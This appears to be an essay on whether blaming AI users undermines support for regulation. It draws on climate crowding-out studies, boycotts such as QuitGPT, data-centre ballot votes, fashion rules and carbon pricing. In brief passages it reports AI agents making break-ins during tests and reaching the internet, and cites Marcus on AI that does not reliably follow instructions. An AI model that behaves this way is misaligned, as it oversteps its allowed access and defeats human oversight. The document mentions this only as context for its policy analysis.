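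In a second experiment, with 1,599 people and only the consumer version, 49.8% of the control group supported the tax, compared with 45% of those who had ticked the checklist. The fall in average support could have been due to chance. A third group ticked the checklist and then wrote about how their habits related to their values, their identity and their view of how people should live, and 57% of them supported the tax. Across both experiments, the checklist alone lowered support by about 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

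A feeling of having done enough does not always turn people against collective action. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three American surveys from 2021 and 2022. Reminding people of their past green behaviour strengthened that feeling, but they remained just as willing to act collectively. Their support for a carbon tax paid by companies increased, while their support for one paid by individuals stayed the same.

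*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on crowding out in Iran and Australia. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated a list of ten climate measures that were mostly individual-level, mostly system-level, or an even mix. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public either rated eight measures, all individual-level or all system-level, or took a science quiz instead. The lists made no significant difference to people's support for government policy or to how much responsibility they assigned to the government.

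However, the second experiment had only about 200 people in each group. A study needs about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Sparkman and colleagues found across their two experiments. Ghasemi's experiments are therefore evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a small one. The correlations were also mixed. Members of the Australian public who said they encountered more individual-level measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less. In both countries, people who thought individual action more effective supported climate policy more but held the government less responsible relative to individuals, so views about responsibility can apparently shift without any loss of support for regulation.

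In *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, Ghasemi and other researchers also tracked 2,778 Australians through annual surveys from 2021 to 2024. They asked about personal habits such as recycling, cycling to work and eating a greener diet, as well as participation in petitions and demonstrations and support for climate policies. In any one year, people who did more in their personal lives also took part in more petitions and demonstrations and supported the policies more.

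To find out whether one led to the other, the researchers separated each person's usual level from the ups and downs around it. In simplified form, their model for policy support was:

support next year − usual support = *a* × (support this year − usual support) + *b* × (personal action this year − usual personal action) + chance

If individual action crowds out support for regulation, someone who usually does four green things a week but does six this year should support climate policy less than usual next year. If small acts lead to bigger ones, that person should support it more than usual. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports that researchers found little evidence of either effect, on policy support or on collective action, and that no effect built up over several years.

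Support for climate policy and collective action declined slightly over the period. Personal habits stayed about the same, so they are an unlikely cause. In *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, Lyne reports Ghasemi's suggestion that the rising cost of living may have left people with less time and money for either.

This is the best evidence against lasting crowding out, but the surveys measured what people did rather than what they were told. An advertisement about personal responsibility could weaken support for regulation without changing anyone's habits, and the surveys would not detect it. Ghasemi similarly cautions that the results are not a reason to dismiss the worry about governments and companies shifting responsibility onto consumers.

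### Why the results differ

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Werfel asked about the tax in the same survey as the checklist, while the Australian surveys were a year apart. A reminder could lower support for an hour or a week without affecting it a year later. Such a brief effect would matter mainly in the last days before a referendum.

The evidence is mixed on whether crowding out persists when people have to act rather than just answer surveys. In *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, Lacasse (2017) randomly assigned some of 125 volunteers to take up a new green habit for three weeks. Those assigned the habit became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but it had little direct effect on their support for policies to cut emissions. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, completing a green task made people neither more nor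 less likely to sign an environmental petition. But in *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support* (2016), an experiment with 283 American students, Democrats who were led to recycle a bottle became less supportive of a campus environmental fund.

The effect also depends on what else participants hear. Goldwert's participants learned only about lifestyle changes, and the carbon tax lost support when it was presented alongside an easier measure. The loss disappeared when people connected their habits to their values or learned how little the easier measure would achieve. Still, some of Ghasemi's participants saw only individual-level measures, and their support didn't fall. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that asking people to propose their own policies, as Hagmann and Liao's team did, may have prompted them to copy what they had just read. They also wonder whether Australians and Iranians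 are less inclined than Americans or Japanese to think that more of one kind of measure must mean less of the other, but they didn't test this directly.

Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. *A review of consistency in climate action* describes the effects of one climate action on another as small and varied. When a true effect is small, some well-designed studies will find it and others will miss it.

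### What survives of the claim

People mostly see the individual and systemic stories as compatible, although Maitra and colleagues say the two are often mutually exclusive. In Sparkman's first experiment, more than 85% of participants thought that climate change required both lifestyle changes and policy changes, whether or not they had just filled in a checklist. However, a message that is only about individuals can slightly and briefly reduce support for a rule, particularly if the rule would cost the listener money or the message makes an easy step look sufficient.

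The essay's argument is also about public debate, on which surveys of individuals provide little evidence. A newspaper has limited pages and a campaign group has limited staff. If a group's two organisers spend the month criticising a singer's videos, they can't spend it on a bill about data centres, even if all their supporters would back both. Chater and Loewenstein make a related point when they urge their fellow behavioural scientists to consider how work on individuals affects the prospects of systemic change. Researchers would have to examine news coverage, budgets and legislative agendas to measure this crowding out.

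None of these studies is about AI, and none tests public shaming. The participants ticked boxes, read advice or compared policies without being accused of doing wrong. Blame might reduce support for regulation more than advice does, because it names a culprit. It might also reduce support less, because people who have just been accused have little reason to feel they have done enough.

Some of the climate results probably carry over to AI. Limited attention isn't peculiar to the climate, and *Costly Distractions* found the same pattern for pensions and health. The finding about costs probably applies too. A rule that makes data-centre operators pay for grid connections resembles the carbon tax on industry, so a campaign about personal use should do little to weaken support for it. A levy on chatbot subscriptions resembles the tax on consumers, so support for it would be more vulnerable. People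 who have given up AI might resent the cost of other measures, such as higher taxes to pay for inspectors, because they feel they have already made their sacrifice.

The effect sizes from climate policy don't apply to AI. Many people settled their views on climate policy years ago, whereas views on AI regulation are newer and may be easier to change in either direction. Many critics of AI also blame other people's behaviour, while the checklists asked participants about their own. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read criticism of AI users, criticism of AI companies, both, or neither. It would then ask whether they support one rule that companies pay for and one that users pay for, and repeat the questions a month later. It would need at least 1,000 people per group, as calculated above.

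### How to word a campaign

Raimi offers four guidelines for campaigns that ask people to change their behaviour without weakening their support for policy. The first is to ask for a few specific changes that make a large difference, so that the campaign achieves something even if it weakens support somewhat. To reduce AI's electricity use, this would mean asking heavy users of agents to send simple tasks to smaller models, rather than asking everybody to stop thanking chatbots.

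The second guideline is to be honest about how much the change will achieve. In the carbon-tax experiments, people who learned how little the green default would do supported it almost as much as before, which offers some reassurance to organisers who fear that people won't bother if they learn the effect is small. A campaign could say that even a very large boycott of chatbots would save little electricity, and that larger savings depend on rules for the operators.

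Raimi also advises choosing a behaviour that resembles the desired policy. Someone who buys an efficient car can easily see the connection with efficiency standards for car makers. Similarly, asking people to turn off automatic AI summaries resembles a proposal that companies should leave them off until the user asks. The audience has to see the resemblance, so Raimi recommends first testing whether a small group sees it.

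A campaign should present the personal step and the policy as parts of the same goal. Appeals to save money are risky because a person who turns down the heating to cut the bill has a reason to oppose a carbon tax. About a third of the participants in Sparkman's first experiment mentioned money when they explained their habits. An appeal to cancel an AI subscription to save £20 a month could likewise attract people who have no interest in regulation.

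Goldwert's results suggest the further precaution of asking for a political act in the same message and explaining why it would work. Her participants' willingness to vote, march or donate depended more on how effective they thought it would be than on how easy it seemed, while ease mattered more for lifestyle changes. The experiment did not test a combined message, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

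In a campaign for artists, the slogan "Stop stealing from artists: delete your image generator" blames the user and leaves out the developer. A safer version would be: "Developers decide whose pictures they copy. Ask your representative to make them get permission first, and hire an illustrator while you wait." Individuals still have something to do, but this version places responsibility on developers and doesn't suggest that hiring an illustrator will solve the problem.

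## When boycotts and local votes can succeed

Boycott organisers also ask individuals to give something up, but they blame a company rather than its customers. A well-organised boycott ends once the company meets the organisers' demand, whereas general scorn for people who use AI may continue whatever the company does.

### What makes a boycott work

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that the most effective boycotts have one clear target and ask little of customers, usually because good alternatives exist. He thinks #DeleteFacebook failed because leaving meant losing family photos and community groups. But conservatives who boycotted Bud Light in 2023 over its work with a transgender influencer only had to drink a different beer.

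Bregman's most famous example, the Montgomery bus boycott, fits only half of this pattern. In 1955 the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, chose a single target, the city's buses, but taking part was difficult because they had to walk or drive to work for 381 days. It is also hard to say how much the bus company's losses helped end segregation on the buses, since the boycott ended after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it.

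Sales data from the 2020 boycott of the food company Goya suggest that a boycott hurts a product more when shoppers have alternatives. The boycott followed the company head's praise of Donald Trump, and it hurt sales of beans, which other brands also sell, more than sales of Goya's distinctive seasoning, the marketing researcher Jura Liaukonyte told WPSU (2023). But Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", deliberately buying Goya products. The company's total sales rose 22% over two weeks, and the increase was gone after three, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Only the 7% of American households that regularly bought Goya could boycott it, while anybody could join the buycott.

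The Bud Light boycott did much more damage. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales were 28% lower in the first three months. They were still down, by 32%, at the end of the year, partly because shops had given Bud Light's shelf space to other brands. People also tend to drink beer with friends, who can see the label. Chatbots have close rivals too, but they have no shelf space to lose, and people mostly use them alone.

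However, most successful boycotts don't win by reducing sales. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, found that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he names media attention as the best predictor of success, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. King studied 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, and about 25% won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. King found these boycotts in five national newspapers, so the success rate is probably lower when unreported boycotts are included.

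*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) separates damage to a company's share price from damage to its image. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more press coverage but had no direct effect on the share price. Large firms were vulnerable to both kinds of damage. An earlier study by King found that coverage was most effective against firms whose reputation had recently fallen. Part of the link between coverage and success may arise because journalists write more about boycotts that already seem to be winning. Still, the results suggest that choosing a famous company with a reputation to protect matters more to a campaign than the number of cancellations.

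### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT began in January 2026 as a boycott of OpenAI. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund that supports Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. They also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. On its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to a fund that opposes AI regulation.

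The campaign grew fastest after a dispute over military AI. In late February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The organisers' count of supporters rose from 17,000 early in the campaign to 700,000 in mid-February and 2.5 million in early March. These totals are a poor guide to how many people quit. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the 2.5 million included people who had only promised to quit or had only shared news of the boycott. In *Raving Against the Machine*, a later interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, the organisers claimed 4.5 million supporters but estimated that they had caused just over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, fewer than one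 for every 20 supporters. Psst.org did not verify either figure.

The best independent data come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number. But the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2% lower than the week before, so the surge does not mean that a large share of users left.

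Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, grew quickly from a small base. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US app store, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

OpenAI changed its position within days. Sam Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the new wording on 3 March. It rules out intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the systems without a further change to the contract. He admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet signed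 the new wording, and the passages Axios published did not cover autonomous weapons.

The speed of the change fits King's finding about reputation, because cancelled subscriptions had barely had time to affect OpenAI's income. But QuitGPT wasn't solely responsible, since many other people had criticised the deal and Anthropic's refusal gave them an obvious comparison. The concession also didn't meet QuitGPT's original demand, which was about donations. The organisers later added surveillance and autonomous weapons to their demands. They were still campaigning in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

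### What the cancellations could cost

Alberto Romero, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimated how much a much larger boycott would reduce OpenAI's revenue. He supposed that ten million users left and that 5% of them had been paying. At $20 a month each, the loss would be:

- 10,000,000 × 5% = 500,000 subscribers
- 500,000 × $20 = $10 million a month
- $10 million × 12 = $120 million a year

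OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 was about $30 billion, so the loss would be 0.4% of it. Romero gives 0.33%, which would be correct for the ten months from March to December, but he doesn't say he counted only those months. The organisers' own estimate of 200,000 cancellations would mean a loss of $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the target.

A longer campaign could do more. If 500,000 subscribers left at the start of every month for a year and none returned, OpenAI would lose $780 million that year, or 2.6% of the target. Bregman also argues that the company was especially vulnerable because it was losing money and its investors were watching subscriber numbers closely. But ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, before the boycott had much support, so a further fall would be weak evidence that the boycott was working.

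### The precedent of #DeleteUber

The #DeleteUber campaign won a concession, although Dash treats it as a case of anger that faded. In January 2017, New York taxi drivers went on strike at an airport over Trump's ban on immigration from seven mostly Muslim countries. Uber turned off its higher peak prices nearby, and many people took this as an attempt to undercut the strike, as The Bold Italic recounts. About 200,000 people deleted their accounts. Fortune (2017) calculated that they made up at most 0.5% of Uber's 40 million monthly users, yet within a week Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had left Trump's business advisory council.

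When Uber prepared to sell shares to the public two years after the #DeleteUber boycott, it told investors that "hundreds of thousands" of customers had left and that this had hurt its business, according to Business Insider's *Uber says the #DeleteUber movement led to 'hundreds of thousands' of people* (2019).

In both campaigns, a company that stood to lose a small part of its business quickly made a small concession that left its major sources of income intact. Kalanick gave up a seat on a council, and OpenAI kept its contract with tighter wording. A boycott of this size therefore has its best chance when its demand matters a great deal to the public but would cost the company little. Campaigners would need far more pressure to end OpenAI's use of artists' work without consent, for example, because the company might have to retrain its models.

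### Harms that rivals share

Lyft gained customers from #DeleteUber, just as Anthropic did from QuitGPT. This shift to rivals is a problem if every provider causes the harm, but not if the complaint is about one company's political donations, because customers who leave no longer help fund them.

If a ChatGPT user moves to Claude and sends the same number of prompts, data centres will use roughly as much electricity as before. The share of use not replaced, in the formula for harm avoided, is therefore close to zero. The move doesn't help an illustrator whose pictures both OpenAI and Anthropic have copied, and it doesn't prevent break-ins by AI agents during tests, since both companies have reported them.

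QuitGPT's website lists environmental damage from data centres among its reasons to leave ChatGPT. It recommends open-source models first, but adds that even Claude or Gemini would be better than ChatGPT. Switching could reduce the environmental damage only if the rival caused less of it per task, and users have little information to compare them. If a company published reliable figures showing that it caused less damage, a boycott of its rivals could reward it and press them to improve.

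### Boycotting all generative AI

A boycott of every provider would avoid the problem of users switching to another provider. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, proposed one in September 2026. He argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that the leading developers admit their work is dangerous but have no serious plan to control the risks. He doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-designed diseases, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on essential infrastructure.

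Marcus turns to a boycott, which he calls a "last but possibly necessary resort", because he doubts that the government will regulate AI in time. Bills to do so are before Congress, but by his account nothing substantial has come to a vote since he testified to the US Senate in 2023 and came away hopeful. He also thinks the White House is too close to OpenAI. King similarly describes boycotts as a possible way to restrain companies when activists believe the state won't.

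He demands that developers stop building, or at least stop releasing, AI that people can't rely on to follow instructions, and that they stop giving such AI access to the internet. He would end the boycott once they had fixed these problems.

Marcus most expected the reply that China would continue anyway. He quotes the political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who wrote that American restraint would be meaningless without China's. In response, he cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who makes the good point that companies building something they consider dangerous should be very sure that China would otherwise build it. He also argues that the United States should make a deal with China, but only the American government could do that, and he proposes the boycott because he doesn't trust that government to act. Trump has since said that the country can't afford to lose its lead over China,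 according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

A general boycott of AI also doesn't meet Bregman's conditions. It would have many targets, and many people would find it hard to join because the older kinds of AI that Marcus praises, such as search engines and route planners, can't write a program or draft a letter. Bregman and QuitGPT's organisers say they are not against AI, so even some of the most committed boycotters might not take part.

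The demand is also hard to meet. Marcus doesn't say how reliable a model would have to be, or who would check. A single developer that complied might lose business to others that didn't, and it would still be boycotted along with the rest of the industry. A narrower demand would work better. For example, campaigners could ask one developer to let outside inspectors confirm that its agents can't reach the internet during security tests. The developer could agree to this without the rest of the industry, and the public could learn whether it had kept its word.

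Marcus's proposal may still be useful as publicity. If media attention matters more than lost sales, a small boycott could help put regulation on the political agenda. Its success would then depend much more on whether legislators acted than on how many people gave up AI.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, local voters in ten American states decided 41 ballot measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that 13 of the measures would have permitted or supported data centres, although CNBC described all 41 as proposed restrictions. Voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them. Opponents won whether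 they needed a "yes" or a "no", so the results don't just reflect a habit of voting against new proposals.

The measures differ greatly in legal force. The table groups them by what voters decided, using Bonatesta's figures.

| What voters did | Measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | No new data centres in the area |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | No large data centres, or only narrow exceptions |
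| Approved a six-month pause | 3 | A delay |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Conditions that developers must meet |
| Refused to rezone land, permit a site, or uphold terms for talks with a developer | 6 | A particular site or project loses its approval or never gets it |
| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 | None in law |
| Rejected a proposed review of large developments | 1 | No new restriction |

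The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where opponents lost. Of their 40 victories, 31 had legal force.

The results are a poor guide to national opinion, since many of the measures were in places where people had already organised against a project. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, but opposition there is broad. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, as reported by Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Opponents worry about electricity and water use, noise and the loss of land, while supporters expect jobs and tax revenue. Black environmental groups had fought such projects for years before the votes, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

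A binding vote avoids the main weakness of a boycott, which is that customers who quit leave everyone else free to continue. A majority of voters can set a rule for every developer in the town, and nobody has to give up a chatbot to vote. Each voter also decides what should happen to everyone, like the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues asked about removing TikTok from the whole campus.

### Whether building moves elsewhere

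Several Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. A data centre using 25 megawatts all year would need about 0.22 TWh of electricity, half of what 100 million people would save by giving up chatbots. But the ban saves no electricity if the developer builds the same data centre somewhere the ban does not apply.

A ban may still give the residents what they wanted, even if another town gets the data centre, because noise and exhaust fumes from gas turbines mostly affect people nearby. It may not protect them from higher electricity prices, because towns on the same grid can share the cost of new demand. A ban could also push data centres towards places where residents have less money or time to fight them. That would be a serious harm, and campaigners would overlook it if they considered only their own town.

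It is too early to know how much construction the November votes will push elsewhere. Long waits for grid connections can make it hard for developers to switch sites. Researchers could follow each blocked project and record whether the developer builds it elsewhere, how large it is, and how long the move takes. They should also compare these projects with similar ones in towns that held no vote, because developers cancel some projects for other reasons. Even a delay could help if a state uses the time to write statewide rules.

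### A checklist for campaigners

1. **Do rival companies cause the same harm?** If they do, a boycott of one company will mostly move the harm to another. Skip to question 4.
2. **Can the company grant the demand, and can outsiders check that it has?** If not, rewrite the demand before asking anyone to quit. State in advance what would end the boycott.
3. **Can customers switch easily, and will journalists cover the campaign?** If both are likely and the company has a reputation to protect, choose a boycott. If customers can't switch easily, heavy press coverage may still be enough, but expect fewer people to join.
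4. **Does a local authority have power over the harm?** It may be able to refuse land for a data centre, but it can't decide how a company trains its models. If it has the power, find out whether voters can pass a binding measure, since an advisory vote will only add political pressure.
5. **Would the harm move somewhere else?** If it stays near the site, a local vote can protect the people who live there. If it affects a whole grid or country, a local vote can at best delay it.
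6. **Do neither if both would miss the cause.** A boycott of OpenAI won't make a lawyer check citations, and a zoning rule won't protect a teenager from a companion chatbot. Put the effort into courts, professional bodies or state and national law.

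## What rules on clothing and carbon emissions have achieved

Maitra and colleagues compare blaming AI users with blaming people for their personal carbon emissions, and other critics compare it with blaming shoppers for fast fashion. These comparisons support upstream regulation only if regulation has worked in those industries. Some rules there have clearly changed what companies do, some are too new to judge, and others were easy to evade.

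### Where clothing does its harm

In the G20 countries, 84% of the greenhouse gas emissions from fashion come from production, from growing the fibre to finishing the garment, according to the Hot or Cool Institute, a sustainability think tank. A shopper who washes clothes in cold water or recycles them can affect only part of the other 16%. Buying fewer clothes could reduce production emissions, but only if factories then make fewer.

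Shoppers also know little about how companies make their clothes. In 2019, for example, the US Labor Department found that some suppliers of the American brand Fashion Nova paid workers in Los Angeles as little as $2.77 an hour. The Roosevelt Institute's *Cheap Clothes, High Costs* (2024) argues that using outside suppliers lets brands benefit from low wages while avoiding liability for them.

### The factory-safety accord

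In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed with garment workers inside, killing at least 1,138 people. Clothing brands and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract rather than a law, but one that legally binds the brands that sign it. Engineers inspect the factories that supply those brands, list the hazards, and check the repairs. Workers can also complain in confidence and have done so more than 4,000 times. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the current version, the International Accord.

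The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the inspectors' own figures. By the end of June 2026, they had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories and confirmed that the factories had corrected 81% of them. Factories said they had corrected another 7%, which inspectors had yet to check. The factories didn't claim to have corrected the remaining 19,000 or so. Almost every factory had problems with its escape routes. Inspectors found about 39% of the hazards only in follow-up inspections, so a single visit to each factory would have missed many of them.

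These figures count the repairs factories made, but don't measure how many lives the repairs saved. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare deaths in these factories with deaths in similar ones outside the programme. Still, shoppers in London or New York could hardly have found out that a fire exit in a Dhaka factory was locked, let alone got it opened.

The programme has large gaps. It covers about 2.5 million workers in Bangladesh, who are only part of the industry. At least 16 people died behind locked exits in a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur area, at premises the programme apparently did not cover. Hundreds of factories in the programme still had unrepaired hazards 13 years after Rana Plaza, according to a statement reproduced with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026).

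A contract also binds only those who sign it. IndustriALL, one of the global unions behind the Accord, reports in *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, said they would not sign the renewed agreement there. IndustriALL also says that factory owners in Bangladesh challenged the Accord in court and that some brands left. The current agreement for Bangladesh runs until 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

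### Rules on textile waste

Extended producer responsibility schemes make companies pay for dealing with their products after customers throw them away. A 2025 EU directive requires every member state to set one up for textiles. The schemes can also reward better design, for example by charging companies less for a durable coat than for a flimsy one.

Similar schemes for packaging and electronic waste have had mixed results. The Hot or Cool Institute warns that badly designed ones moved the burden to poorer countries, and that brands found ways to pass it on to consumers. Exports of used clothes can also move the burden abroad, since about 30% of them go straight to landfill or an incinerator on arrival. A scheme that counted only the clothes collected in Europe would treat those clothes as a success. Fees that cover only waste disposal also do little about the 84% of emissions that come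 from production, unless they lead companies to make fewer clothes or longer-lasting ones.

Since July 2026, the EU has also banned large companies from destroying unsold clothes and shoes, and the ban will extend to medium-sized companies in 2030. It is too new to have clear results. Companies that can't destroy surplus stock have to store it, discount it or give it away, which should discourage them from producing too much. But they might also send it abroad, and most of the emissions come from production, before any stock is left unsold. Researchers judging the ban should therefore count how many garments companies make as well as how many they destroy.

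### France's levy on ultra-fast fashion

France has gone further and charged companies for selling certain clothes. The final text of its law, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à réduire l’impact environnemental de l’industrie textile* (2026), defines ultra-fast fashion by a very large number of new products and little incentive to repair them. If mending a €5 T-shirt costs €15, for example, most people will throw it away.

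The levy began on 1 September 2026. It starts at 50 cents for underwear, €2 for a T-shirt, €9 for jeans and €12 for a jacket, and the highest rate will reach €19.50 by 2030, as BNN Bloomberg's *France takes aim at ultra-fast fashion with new levy* (2026) reports. A company can ask to have the levy capped at half of the product's price before tax. On jeans priced at €30 before tax, the levy would be €9, or 30% of the price. On €10 jeans, the cap would reduce it to €5.

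The money goes to Refashion, the organisation that handles textile waste for producers. But the government says its aim is to change how companies behave. The minister's office told Carenews that ideally every company would comply, so nobody would have to pay (*Un malus financier s’applique désormais aux produits de l’ultra fast-fashion*, 2026).

To help get honest information from companies, the law also lets Refashion automatically collect data from shopping websites, even if their terms of use forbid it. Sellers based abroad must appoint a representative in France who takes on their obligations. From January 2027 the law will ban advertising for ultra-fast fashion, and influencers who promote it could face fines of up to €100,000. In August the government still had to publish several details, including the thresholds that define ultra-fast fashion, according to FashionUnited's *France's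 anti-fast fashion law*.

Environmental groups mainly complain that the law covers too little. The minister's office has said that the levy won't apply to H&M or Zara. When the Senate backed an earlier version in 2025, a campaigner from Friends of the Earth France said that version left out at least 90% of the clothing sold in the country (Newswav's *French Senate backs law to regulate ultra fast fashion giants*). The advertising ban also generally exempts online services based in other EU countries.

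The same narrow scope has caused a trade dispute. In September the Chinese commerce ministry said the law appeared to break the World Trade Organization's rule against discrimination and threatened to respond, according to Yicai Global's *China Urges France to Halt Anti-Ultra-Fast Fashion Law* (2026). A levy on every company that sells similar clothes would do more for the environment and be easier to defend as fair.

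There is no good evidence yet on whether the French levy works. A separate EU charge of €3 on small parcels began in July, and imports of such parcels from China then fell by up to 40%, according to Euronews' *Is France’s new ultra-fast fashion levy ‘discriminatory’?* (2026). This suggests that sellers or shoppers respond quickly to a charge. But sellers can ship goods in bulk to European warehouses instead, so the number of garments may have fallen much less than the number of parcels.

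A levy has one advantage over a boycott. Doherty (2026) warns in *Fixing Fast Fashion* that a company facing a partial boycott may cut its prices further to attract people who care mainly about price. The company would have to pay a levy on those sales too.

### The case for cheap clothes

In a December 2025 essay on Econlib, an economics website, Joy Buchanan argues that fast fashion has solved the important problem of clothing billions of people affordably. Countries such as Bangladesh and Vietnam reduced poverty by making clothes for export. Bangladesh's GDP per person was under $500 in 1998 and is now over $2,500. Cheap clothes also give people on low incomes the variety that only the rich once had.

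The rise in Bangladesh's income had many causes, so the two GDP figures don't show how much of it came from clothing. But the objection is serious, and its strength depends on the rule. The Accord changes how factories make clothes, and millions of people still work in the factories it covers. A levy is meant to reduce sales, so some garment workers could lose their jobs. It also raises prices most for people who buy the cheapest clothes.

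A levy on only the cheapest clothes may also miss the people who do the most damage. The Hot or Cool Institute estimates that the richest fifth of a population causes, on average, 20 times as many emissions from fashion as the poorest fifth. Buchanan accepts that waste and microplastics are externalities, and thinks a tax on new garments to pay for recycling is worth considering. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which clothes to tax and how much.

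### Whether carbon prices work

Climate policy has a longer record and much better evidence. A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or a requirement to hold permits. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues (2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. They included only studies that tried to isolate the effect of the price, for example by comparing companies that paid it with similar ones that didn't.

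*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations* found that at least 17 of the 21 carbon pricing schemes reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. After a correction for publication bias, the range was 4% to 15%. The same kind of correction reduced the average effect of unpaid persuasion to zero in the review by Hardaker and colleagues. The two reviews measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the evidence for carbon prices held up much better after correction.

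The review left out more than 50 schemes that had no scientific evaluation, and it didn't cover the recent rise in carbon prices, according to *Carbon pricing works, major meta-study finds* (2024). The schemes that researchers chose to study may not be typical.

An earlier review of 37 studies, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (Green, 2021), reported smaller cuts, generally 0% to 2% a year. Part of the difference is that Green's figures are annual. A cut of 2% a year for five years comes to nearly 10%, well within the later review's range. But a scheme at the bottom of Green's range doesn't reduce emissions, however long it runs. Both reviews suggest that carbon prices usually help, but not that the prices charged so far are enough by themselves.

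### Searching 1,500 climate policies

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked for sudden, large drops in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries. They then checked whether a new or stricter policy could explain each drop. Most studies instead start with a policy and estimate its effect.

To find the drops, they compared each country with others, after allowing for population, economic growth and the weather. For example, if a country's transport emissions fell by 15% while those of comparable countries stayed level, this would count as a drop of about 15%. They found 69 large drops and matched 63 of them to at least one policy introduced or tightened at about the same time. The average drop was 19.4% overall, and ranged from 12.6% in transport to 26% in electricity.

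The count of 63 understates how many of the roughly 1,500 policies in the database worked. The method could detect only emissions drops above a minimum size, which ranged from 4.5% to 13%, so it missed smaller successes. Most of the 63 cases also involved two or more policies.

Matching drops in emissions to policies is the weakest step. Spread evenly, 1,500 policies would come to about nine for each sector in each country over 25 years, so some drops would fall close to a new policy by chance. The findings about particular policies are clues to what works, and each needs support from studies of that policy.

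Taxes were the only policy that did about as well alone as in combination with others. Bans in the buildings sector coincided with an average drop in emissions of 32% when combined with other policies, but only 13% when used alone. No large drop coincided with labels alone. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government had combined a minimum carbon price with support for renewable energy, tighter pollution standards and an announced end to coal power.

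Carbon prices worked best in industry and, in richer countries, in electricity, where profit-maximising companies make most of the decisions. Households are less likely to respond to a price alone. In the electricity sector of developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in emissions linked to a carbon price. The OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low.

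Even the successes were small compared with what governments have promised. If all 41 countries matched the average success in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26% of the gap between expected emissions and the Paris Agreement's targets.

### Rules that tell people how to live

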